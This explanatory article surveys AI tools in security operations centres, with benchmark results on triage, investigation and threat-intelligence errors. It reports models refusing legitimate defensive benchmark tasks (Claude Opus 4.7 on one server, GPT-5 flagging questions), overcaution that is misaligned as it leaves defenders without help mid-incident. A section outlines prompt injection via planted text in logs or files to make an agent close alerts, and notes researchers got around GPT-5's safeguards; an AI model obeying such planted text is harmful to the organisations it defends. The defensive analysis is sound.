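# How attackers can mislead AI tools used in threat analysis and incident response

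## What do AI tools do in threat analysis and incident response?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from telemetry, the logs, measurements and event records that systems produce about their own activity. For example, a web server records each page request, a login service records each sign-in attempt, and a laptop's security software records each program that starts. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these records in one place, searches them and raises alerts. An alert is a short record that some activity matched a detection rule, for example when one outside address causes dozens of errors on a web server within a few minutes.

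Most recorded activity is harmless, and the SOC has to find the security incidents within it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an "event" as anything observable that happens on a computing asset, such as a login or a software update. It defines an "incident" as an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy.

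*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides that work into detection, analysis and response. Analysis starts with triage, in which junior analysts either dismiss an alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues for investigation. Investigators search the logs for related activity and compare what they find with threat intelligence, which consists of reports and data about attackers and their tools, methods and infrastructure. Sometimes they also attempt attribution, which means judging who carried out the attack. During response, the SOC works to contain the damage, remove the intruder and restore the systems.

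The volume of alerts makes automation attractive. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. A team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Nearly half were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% came from failed attacks.

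### Summarising, recommending, investigating, acting

Language models now do several jobs in this process, and the jobs differ in how much of the judgement passes to the model.

The simplest use is summarising. A person picks a document or a batch of logs, and the model returns a shorter or plainer version. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations and collected 15 uses for language models, some already in practice and some only imagined. Almost all the interviewees found the models helpful for condensing threat intelligence. A bad summary can still do harm because the reader won't know what the model left out, but the reader has chosen the source and still makes the decision.

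Some models recommend a verdict or a next step. For example, a model might suggest that the analyst close an alert because it resembles last month's false alarm. The quality of the decision then depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer with less checking than they would give their own work.

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own searches or commands over several steps. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the SOC of a large university, mostly using GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on the SOC's own hardware. Given an alert about a suspicious outside address, the agent looks up the address with reputation services, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. It then checks which device held that machine's network address at the time and who owns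 the device. Each query depends on the previous answer. All the agent's tools were read-only, so a failed run could waste an investigation but could not change anything on the network.

The agent's reports contained an account of the evidence, a verdict and a recommendation. Across 108 cases, analysts reused some or all of the text in 98, but agreed with the verdict in only 72 and kept the recommendation in 74. Banstola and colleagues note that this measures adoption, not accuracy, because the analysts had read the agent's reasoning before they decided. Still, it shows that people can use an AI's evidence and reject its conclusion, which matters when an attacker is trying to change that conclusion.

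Finally, some agents lock accounts, block addresses or cut machines off from the network. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that a company of more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response with a language model. One analyst considered automated actions too risky, while another argued that acting late is worse than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. That argument is weaker for a production server. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, with the level matched to the complexity and risk of the task.

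### A worked example: one alert on a web server

Suppose a company runs a public web server, and its SIEM raises a routine alert because a single outside address has caused a burst of "bad request" errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a triage test built from recorded telemetry. Two rules for this kind of error produced 220 of the test's 225 attack alerts.

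An AI agent receives the alert and searches the logs for other activity from that address. It finds requests for many pages that don't exist, failed logins under several user names, one successful login and then a file upload. The account owner's mailbox contains a recent email asking for the password. The agent concludes that an intruder stole the password, got in and left a malicious file. It then searches threat intelligence for the file's features, finds a report about a criminal group that uses a similar file, and names that group as the attacker. It recommends blocking the address, isolating the server, resetting the password and looking for the group's other known tools.

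| Step | What the AI infers | What it inherits | What an outsider could have written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The errors deserve a closer look | The rule's match, the source address and the time | Web addresses requested |
| Log search | Which records belong together | The source address and time in the alert | Web addresses requested, user names tried |
| Judgement about what happened | The login and upload were one successful attack | The records that the search returned, and no others | File contents, email text |
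| Attribution | A particular group did it | The judgement that the file is malicious and part of this attack | File contents, published reports about attackers |
| Recommended response | Which actions fit this attack and this group | Every conclusion above | Possibly nothing new |

The last column needs careful reading because a log entry mixes data from the server and the visitor. The server records the time, the connecting address and the error code. It also copies in the web address requested and the user name tried, both of which the visitor supplies. A visitor can therefore put strange text into the company's SIEM without breaking into anything, by asking for a page with a strange name. An attacker also influences the fields the server fills in, by choosing where to connect from and how many errors to cause.

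The column on inheritance matters just as much, because by the last step the agent may read no outside text and still rely on a premise that an outsider supplied four steps earlier. For example, a recommendation to hunt for one group's tools looks sensible if the attack was correctly attributed to that group, and the attribution looks sensible if the file really was part of the attack.

This kind of mistake also happens without an attacker. In one case that Banstola and colleagues examined, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that tells visitors their internet address. The alert included, as documentation, a link to a page about a password-stealing program known to use such services. The agent reported that program as though it were on the machine, even though it also wrote in its draft that no matching process had been found there. It reached a verdict of "malicious" because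 it mistook the documentation for a finding.

### Two ways to mislead the tool

An attacker who knows that a model will read this material has two broad options, planted instructions and planted evidence. A planted instruction, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, is text that the attacker puts in data so that a model reading it obeys it. In the web-server example, it might sit in a requested address or in the uploaded file, and its aim might be to have the agent close the alert. Planted evidence is false or misleading data that contains no instruction but leads whoever reasons from it to a wrong conclusion. The same attacker might make the requests resemble a routine security scan, or give the file features that point to another group. The difference matters for defence because a planted instruction works only if the model treats data as orders, so one can at least hope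 to separate the two. Planted evidence works through ordinary reasoning from the available facts, so it could also mislead a human analyst.

Practitioners already think about prompt injection, or planted instructions. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of risks they presented to interviewees because they wanted to discuss consequences rather than attack techniques, but the interviewees kept raising it.

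### How to tell whether triage works

Triage can escalate or dismiss both attacks and harmless activity, so counting its errors requires four numbers. The table gives these numbers for one of the tools that Tsegai and colleagues ran on ALERT-BENCH, calculated from their published rates. The tool used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is far behind the models of late 2026. It read each alert, made up to three searches, and decided whether to escalate or dismiss it.

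| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 134 | 91 | 225 |
| Benign alerts | 1 | 1,021 | 1,022 |
| Total | 135 | 1,112 | 1,247 |

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 134 out of 135, or 99%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool escalates, here 134 out of 225, or 60%. The missed-attack rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of real attacks that the tool dismisses, here 91 out of 225, or 40%. It always equals one minus recall. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.74, and it is high only when both are high.

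The same tool has an accuracy of 93%, meaning that 93% of all its decisions are correct. A tool that dismissed every alert would miss every attack but still score 82%, because it would be right about all 1,022 benign alerts. It would also send no work to the analysts, so no tool could beat it on a measure of time saved. In ALERT-BENCH, 18% of alerts came from an attack, which is a high share. At the supercomputing centre, about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack, so dismissing everything would be about 99.99% accurate.

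Rare attacks also distort precision. If the GPT-4.1 tool kept the rates in the table on a day with 100,000 alerts, ten of them from a successful attack, it would escalate about six of the ten, along with roughly 98 harmless alerts. Its precision would fall from 99% to about 6%. The exact figure means little, because the false-alarm rate used to calculate it comes from a single wrongly escalated alert. But the effect has long been known in the field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the researcher Axelsson, who showed that even a very accurate detector overwhelms its users with false alarms when real attacks are scarce.

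The missed-attack rate also has a weakness, because these studies count alerts rather than intrusions. All 225 attack alerts in the table come from one simulated campaign, and an analyst who received 134 of them would presumably have noticed the attack. But if an intruder sets off only one or two alerts and the tool dismisses them, the analyst has no other alerts to go on. Some intruders set off no alerts at all, which leaves a triage tool with nothing to escalate. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they matched against the alert records.

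### How widely SOCs use and trust these tools

The most recent broad figures come from the SANS Institute, a security training company. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78% of 536 security and IT professionals actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. The share across all organisations is probably lower, because every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to. SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Microsoft and Google, whose products many respondents use. A separate poll on Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page gives a similar figure, 79% of security operations centres (SOCs), but only 36% had built the tools into a defined workflow.

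Much of this use is still limited. Among the organisations in Bromiley's survey that use AI, 27% describe it as mature and part of daily operations, and another 11% as critical. Only 7% let it run with very little oversight. The most common use is incident investigation, at 47%, with automated incident response at 39%. A year earlier the most common use was spotting anomalies, so use has shifted towards the later steps of the web-server example, where more of the input comes from earlier steps.

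Complaints have grown along with use. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. About two-thirds said an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past twelve months, and 9% said it had happened more than twenty times. Teams that use AI tools for more things will see more failures, so the rise in complaints doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse.

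Trust in AI tools depends on the task. When no person is involved in the decision, 49% of respondents had confidence in AI to classify threats and 37% to do triage, but only 30% to confirm that a threat is real. In *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley told Help Net Security that this comes from experience, because the tools do well on structured problems and badly on new ones that depend on context.

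Most teams may not be able to tell how often their own tool is wrong. Time and cost savings are the most common measure of success, at 45%. Only 25% track recall, the one figure that would show whether a tool is dismissing real attacks.

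## Where do AI investigations go wrong when nobody is trying to fool them?

Few security teams count the attacks that their AI tools dismiss, so the best evidence about those mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are tests where researchers already know the right answers. The intruders in these tests attacked computers and sometimes hid their tracks, but they did not try to fool an AI.

### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

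The error counts in the previous section came from one of five tools that Tsegai and colleagues compared on ALERT-BENCH. They started with four days of logs from a test network where an intruder searched a website for hidden pages, looked for weaknesses in its WordPress software, and gained administrator rights on a machine. They replayed the logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

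Each tool received one alert and nothing else. It could look up related alerts, search the records for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, or look for unusual patterns. Then it had to escalate or dismiss the alert. The test included choosing what to search for, as an analyst must.

All five tools used GPT-4.1 and the same search functions. They differed in how they organised the model's reasoning.

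| Method | How it works | Tool calls allowed | Attacks missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and searching, so that each result guides the next search | 5 | 116 (52%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51%) |
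| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 10 | 158 (70%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the study.)

Using more computation didn't help. Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), about 5,100 per alert, and missed the fewest attacks. Self-Consistency used about 28,000 and missed 31 more. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,400 and missed 67 more. This doesn't prove that extra reasoning does harm, since the methods differ in several ways at once. But the two methods that reviewed their own verdicts had fewer correct answers after the review than before it, which is relevant to the later question of whether a second AI can check the first.

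The methods also missed different attacks. All five missed the same 26 of the 225, and all five caught only 32. They disagreed on the other 167, so GPT-4.1 could usually reach the right verdict from these logs, but whether it did depended on how the investigation went. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would cut the missed-attack rate to 12%, but it would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts along with the 199 real attacks, and require paying for all five investigations.

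### When a search finds nothing

The transcripts of these investigations show that ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attacks far more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other three methods dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing.

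Those percentages imply that ReAct found nothing for 70 of the attack alerts and dismissed 69 of them, while Direct-Prompt found nothing for 55 and dismissed 44. When their searches returned records, each method missed 47 attacks. ReAct was no worse than Direct-Prompt at judging the records it found, but its longer investigations more often ended with no records, and the agent then closed the alert.

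An empty result shows only that one particular query matched nothing, so it is weak evidence that a system is safe. In the web-server example from the previous section, suppose the agent searches for successful logins from the suspicious address within ten minutes of the alert. If the intruder logged in an hour later, or from a second address, the search correctly returns nothing even though the break-in happened.

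In ALERT-BENCH, there was usually more to find. Tsegai and colleagues designed another system, AIDA, after seeing these failures. It used the same model and search functions and retrieved at least some records for all 225 attack alerts.

Dismissing an alert because the investigation found nothing is also usually the right call, which makes the habit hard to notice. Across the five methods, investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts and 211 missed attacks, so about 82% of the dismissals were right. In a real SOC, where attacks are far rarer, that percentage would be much higher, and an analyst who spot-checked a few dozen dismissals would probably find no mistakes.

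Empty searches may not explain all the missed attacks. The five methods missed attacks 602 times, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned records. The link between empty searches and dismissals is also only a correlation. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two had, but an attack that leaves few traces may also produce a less suspicious alert, so the agent might have dismissed some of those alerts whatever it searched for.

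A related weakness is that the tools found little evidence before closing an alert. Dismissals should rest on stronger evidence than escalations, because people may never look at a dismissed alert again. Yet four of the five methods made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. The fifth method, Direct-Prompt, showed no difference.

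The tools made roughly the same number of attempts in both cases, so the gap is in what those attempts returned. Part of the gap may arise because most of the dismissed alerts were harmless, and a harmless alert may have less related activity to find. Still, none of the five methods required a minimum amount of evidence before dismissing an alert, so an attacker who can make searches return nothing could exploit this.

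### Is ALERT-BENCH a fair test?

The 40% missed-attack rate depends heavily on which alerts are in the sample. Two web-error rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script could escalate every alert from those two rules and dismiss the rest without reading any logs. It would catch 220 attacks, raise no false alarms and score an F1 of about 0.99, higher than any AI system in the study.

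Such a script would be useless elsewhere, because broken links and badly written software also cause web errors, and a real SOC would see plenty of harmless alerts from the same rules. The AI tools had no way to detect that this sample had none. The hard part of triaging such an alert is telling a malicious burst of errors from a harmless one, and ALERT-BENCH can't measure that skill if every burst is malicious.

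Some of these "missed attacks" also may not have deserved escalation. Various kinds of scanning produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts, and the other two came when the intruder gained administrator rights. Public websites get scanned constantly, and an analyst might reasonably close an alert about a scan that achieved nothing. In ALERT-BENCH the scans belonged to a larger campaign, so closing one counts as an error, but an agent looking at a single alert may have had a defensible reason to close it.

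The main comparison also uses an old model, runs each method only once, and covers just one campaign, which the researchers chose because it had the fewest alerts. So I wouldn't expect the 40% to carry over to any particular SOC. The findings about searches are more reliable because they compare the same model under different conditions. An agent that reads too much into an empty search on this network would probably do the same on another.

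### Most questions right, few investigations finished

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the deeper investigation that follows triage. Its benchmark, SIABENCH, has 229 questions across 25 scenarios from training sites for security analysts, including ransomware, phishing and compromised servers. In each scenario, an agent receives evidence, such as captured network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and a Linux machine with tools for examining it. The agent then answers questions about what happened, one at a time.

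| Model | Average share of questions right | Scenarios fully solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 |

The two best models, both from 2025, did much better than their predecessors, but each still left at least one wrong or missing answer in most scenarios. They were good at spotting scans, which leave an obvious pattern in the traffic, and worse when the attacker had disguised or encoded something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a third of the questions in the one hard scenario that involved a memory copy.

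The way models fail has changed too. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of all questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1%, ran out of turns on 4% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 fails far less often overall, but most of its failures are confident wrong answers, which are harder for a reader to notice than an agent giving up.

For both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most common cause of failure was what Jajodia and colleagues call question dependency, where one failed answer ruins the later ones that rely on it. For example, if the agent can't extract a malicious PDF from the captured traffic, it can't answer any questions about what the PDF does. The second most common cause was wrong commands, such as calling a tool with the wrong options.

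The wording of a question could also lead a model to the wrong answer. Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini which address was behind a port scan, a search for services that a computer exposes to the network. The model looked at which machines had exchanged the most data and named the victim instead. When the researchers asked whether there was any evidence of a scan, and if so who was behind it, the model compared the ports contacted and named the right machine. An alert title like "port scan detected" might have a similar effect, since it also presupposes a scan, which the agent should be checking for.

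Less guidance can also make results worse. When the question mentioned a PHP file, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a web address that an attacker had visited. Without that hint, it searched the computer's memory only for addresses that ended in the file types of programs and archives, so it missed the PHP address. This is another case of the empty-search problem, because the record was in the evidence but the search didn't cover it.

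Solutions to SIABENCH's scenarios are public, so a model may have seen them in training. To address this, the researchers reworded the scenarios, renamed the files, and also tested models on some challenges published after their training data ended. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions on these newer challenges, but the much weaker GPT-4o answered 15. This suggests that the new challenges were easy, which makes GPT-5's score weaker evidence against memorization.

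SIABENCH also has 135 triage cases, of which 55 are real attacks and 80 are false alarms. GPT-5 recognised 52 of the attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks and 73 false alarms. GPT-5 missed about 5% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 2%, while the GPT-4.1 tools in ALERT-BENCH missed 40% or more.

Better models probably explain part of the gap, but the task was also easier. Each case came with a slice of network traffic that contained the activity behind the alert, so the agent didn't have to work out where to look. In ALERT-BENCH, that step most often separated ReAct from Direct-Prompt. A SOC that wants to know how well its own tool will do should therefore ask whether the tool receives the evidence or has to find it.

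### The arithmetic of long investigations

Small error rates compound when a conclusion depends on many steps. Suppose each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the conclusion needs all n of them. The chance that the whole investigation is right is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
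| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would get about 60% of ten-step investigations entirely right. To reach 90%, it would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step.

This can be checked against real results from SIABENCH, which has about nine questions per scenario. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 81.7%, the formula gives a 16% chance of solving a scenario completely, or about 4 scenarios out of 25. At GPT-5's average, it gives between 3 and 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 actually solved 8 and GPT-5 solved 5, so the formula's estimates were too low.

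The usual explanation would be that errors cluster. Imagine two tools that each answer 80% of questions correctly over 100 investigations of ten questions each. The first makes its errors at random, so it gets about 11 investigations entirely right and makes a mistake or two in most of the others. The second gets 80 investigations entirely right and 20 entirely wrong. The two tools need different supervision. An analyst has to check every report from the first for stray mistakes, whereas one mistake in a report from the second is a strong sign that the rest of it is wrong too.

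Errors can cluster because one wrong answer leads to another, as with the PDF, or because some cases are harder than others. SIABENCH's published scores allow a rough test. Repeating the calculation separately for each type of evidence and level of difficulty, still assuming independent errors within each group, predicts 7.6 full solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.6 for GPT-5, close to the real 8 and 5. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for nearly all the clustering.

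Question dependency could still matter, because when one wrong answer leads to others, the average score of the group also falls, and some groups contain only one scenario. Twenty-five scenarios are too few to separate the two causes.

The formula also ignores that an agent can recover when a later search contradicts an earlier mistake, and that some mistakes don't affect the conclusion. On the other hand, SIABENCH supplies the questions for the agent to investigate. In the web-server example, nobody tells the agent to look in the account owner's mailbox, and an investigation can fail because the agent never thinks to look there.

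### Do newer models do better?

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2026 without giving them a list of questions. It used published reports to reconstruct intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers and mixed them into simulated everyday activity, so that fewer than 0.07% of the log records belonged to an attack. The agent starts with three leads, two of them false, then searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records for each action it attributes to the attacker.

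The scoring is based on whether the records are enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. About 70% of the actions take at least two records to establish. For example, one record might show that a process with a certain number created a file, and another might show which program had that number. Both are needed to show that the program created the file.

The table covers actions that the available logs could establish. The last column counts only the 43 investigations with at least three such actions.

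| Model | Searches returned enough evidence | Report cited enough evidence | Every action covered, of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% | 0 |

Newer models find more evidence. With complete logs, running only the searches that came with the leads would have turned up enough evidence for 16% of the actions, while GPT-6-Astra found enough for 80%. But for over a third of the actions where it had found enough evidence, its report lacked that evidence. People who rely on the report to decide which machines to clean can't see this gap unless they go back to the searches.

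These scores measure citations, so they may understate what the agents understood. A report can describe an action correctly but cite the wrong record. The benchmark also counts evidence as found once a record's identifier appears in the search results, even if the model ignored it. Requiring agents to cover every action is also a strict standard, although an intruder can return through a single overlooked access point.

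Wang and colleagues also removed the network logs and kept those from individual computers. The average share of actions with enough cited evidence fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence for them. The average stayed steady because the reports now supported new ones.

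Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but one case had a clear cause. An agent using MiniMax-M3 kept relying on a source of web logs that no longer existed, and never found the records on the computer that showed how a malicious file had got there. A team that tests a tool on one set of logs and then changes what it collects could easily miss a loss like this if it watches only the average.

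An agent's starting point also shapes what it finds. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on investigating disk copies of ten hacked cloud servers. Each copy came with alerts from a security product, but the alerts covered only 30–40% of the attacker's actions. The rest had left subtle traces on the disk, such as altered settings. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for detecting problems and 65.7% for planning fixes, but no model handled any server completely.

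The models generally found what the alerts pointed to and often missed the rest. On average they scored 75.4% for finding malicious files, processes and connections, but 58.8% for finding persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep access after a restart or clean-up. The conventional scanner in the same study scored only 2.1% on persistence. The models seldom searched the whole disk on their own, so an intrusion that set off no alert had a good chance of staying hidden.

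The models' plans for fixing the damage tended to be incomplete rather than wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% on detection but 36.0% on planning. A typical plan would stop the malicious program and delete its file but not change the stolen passwords. Three AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, gave these scores, so small differences between models mean little.

Claude Opus 4.7 also refused every attempt at one server, infected by a self-spreading software package, and its average excludes that server. GPT-5 had flagged some of SIABENCH's defensive questions as policy violations, and Jajodia and colleagues had to get around its safeguards to finish the test. A refusal is at least easy to see, but a SOC that depends on one model could be left without help in the middle of an incident.

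A model can misjudge an attack even when it has the right evidence. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short bundles of related logs from known attacks and asked how far each attack had got. The options were preparation, execution, a visible result, or not enough evidence to say. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In one example, a web log records a request that tries to read the server's password file, and the server answers with a success code. The code shows only that the server handled the request, but it can be mistaken for proof that the theft succeeded. Confirming that the command ran and the attacker received the file also requires the computer's own activity log and the network traffic. The models sometimes chose the correct stage but gave flawed reasons for it, so confirming that a verdict is right does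 not confirm the explanation that the next step will build on.

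## Why do AI tools misread threat intelligence, and can attackers plant it?

After an agent works out what happened on a network, it often uses threat intelligence to learn who might be responsible and what they may do next. It usually starts from an indicator, a technical trace such as an internet address, a domain name or a file's digital fingerprint that may link one attack to others.

### From one domain name to a response plan

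*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages between the indicator and the response. In its example, computers at a healthcare organisation are contacting newly registered domains. The security team first looks for context and finds reports that connect the domains to QakBot, a program that steals banking details and installs other malware. In the next stage, attribution, the team names a criminal group called TA577 as the likely attacker because it has used the same infrastructure.

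The team then predicts that the attackers will move on to Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling hacked machines, and end with ransomware, because past attacks of this kind did. In the last stage, mitigation, the team writes detection rules for those tools and patches its vulnerable email servers first.

As in the web-server example, a mistake about the domains would carry through to the response plan. Meng and colleagues saw something similar when an AI tool analysed a real attack from 2023, in which criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. The tool first mistook this for a generic attack on Microsoft's web server software. It then named the group Silence because a downloader associated with that group had turned up, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. Finally, it predicted an ordinary ransomware case with one victim and missed that the breach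 would spread through suppliers to organisations such as the BBC.

Meng and colleagues argue that early mistakes enter later stages as facts, with little chance of being disproved there. But the later mistakes in the MOVEit case also had their own causes, such as the misleading downloader, so correcting the first mistake might not have prevented the rest.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Meng and colleagues tested general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, as well as models adapted for security work, which they call agents. All of these are well behind the models of late 2026. They took the tasks from existing benchmarks and real threat reports, and found three types of failure.

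| Failure type | Example | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation: treating things that appear together as connected | A Microsoft bulletin listed many flaws, and a report said attackers had used one of them. GPT-5 concluded that they had used all of them. | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory sources: choosing badly between reports that disagree | Some advisories said patches fully dealt with the 2021 attacks on Exchange email servers, while others warned that intruders' back doors remained. A search tool using Qwen accepted the reassuring version. | 35.9% | 26.4% |
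| Weak generalisation: applying old patterns to new threats | Attackers had moved to a newer program called BumbleBee, but the security model Cyber-Zero still suggested Cobalt Strike. | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of all cases, and one case can show several failures. The overall figure of 11.6% for spurious correlations looks like a mistake, because the study reports 17.7% for the same security models on just one kind of spurious correlation, which is reading too much into incidental details such as the victim's region. The table is therefore poor evidence that security training helps models avoid spurious correlations.

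The other percentages are also approximate, because AI models did most of the sorting. Four models labelled each failure twice, and people checked only the cases where the labels disagreed or changed, fewer than 1.8% of the total. The resulting mix of failure types was close to what human annotators found, but the models and annotators could still have labelled individual cases differently.

Threat intelligence sources often contradict each other, partly because the information goes out of date and partly because companies see different parts of an attack. Companies also use different names for the same group. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Russian state-sponsored group that different reports call APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium. A search for one name can miss reports that use another, and can rank reports about a similar group above the right ones.

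Meng and colleagues found that different names rarely changed an attribution, because the reports still described the same infrastructure and methods. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because a model can link reports through shared infrastructure only if the search finds both. Across ten models, search methods designed for threat intelligence improved results by up to 11.3% on tasks that combine several reports and by up to 35.2% on tasks that match entries between security databases.

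### Can the models read a full report?

Threat reports are often long and mention many attackers besides the one they are about. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) noticed that earlier studies with impressive results had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. They instead tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to extract the attacking group, the start date, the vulnerabilities used and the method of attack.

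Precision was 0.76, so about a quarter of what the models extracted was wrong, even though nobody had tampered with the reports. The reports contained a lot of true information about other attacks, such as mentions of a different group that once used the same method, and the models confused it with the attack in question.

The models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. A team that asks twice which vulnerability the attackers used might get two answers and patch the wrong one first. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, but these models were badly overconfident. A team that automatically accepted their high-confidence answers would accept many wrong ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt or training the models further on the task only partly helped.

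Newer models have the same trouble with these reports. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol on the same collection. The models found most of the right answers but gave even more wrong ones, with precision between 0.03 and 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, while the answer key had at most two. All three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable, typically said they were 80–90% confident or more when only 5–32% of their answers were correct.

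Qian counted every extra name as an error, but the answer key listed only the main ones, so these precision figures don't show that models have got worse since Mezzi and colleagues' study. About 20% of the supposed errors were relevant to the attack but missing from the key. Another 66% were things the report mentioned only as background, and just 1% had no support in the text. Although AI models made these judgements too, it is clear enough that the tested models seldom invented a name. They had trouble telling who carried out the attack from who else the report discussed, as GPT-5 did with the Microsoft bulletin.

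Matching an attack to known techniques is harder than finding names. Analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to compare attacks and decide what to look for. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra security training, all old by now, on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts. Between 18% and 35% of the techniques the models named were right, and the models found only 14–23% of the techniques the experts had identified. The extra training didn't help, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 28% to 24%.

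The models were better at explaining how an attack worked than at identifying who was behind it. For accuracy, o3-mini averaged 4.6 out of 5 on causes and 3.7 on attackers, while GPT-4o averaged 3.5 and 1.5. The scores came from an AI judge, which its developers had adjusted until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. A report usually states how an attack worked, but profiling the attacker often means combining clues from several sources.

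*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on a similar task. The models received detailed records of malicious programs running in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing them safely, rather than finished reports. They scored an F1 of 0.71–0.72 for identifying techniques, compared with about 0.25 for the best model in Chen and colleagues' test. Newer models are probably much better at this, but the two tests are too different to say by how much. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) found that a single choice about how to run a security benchmark can change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

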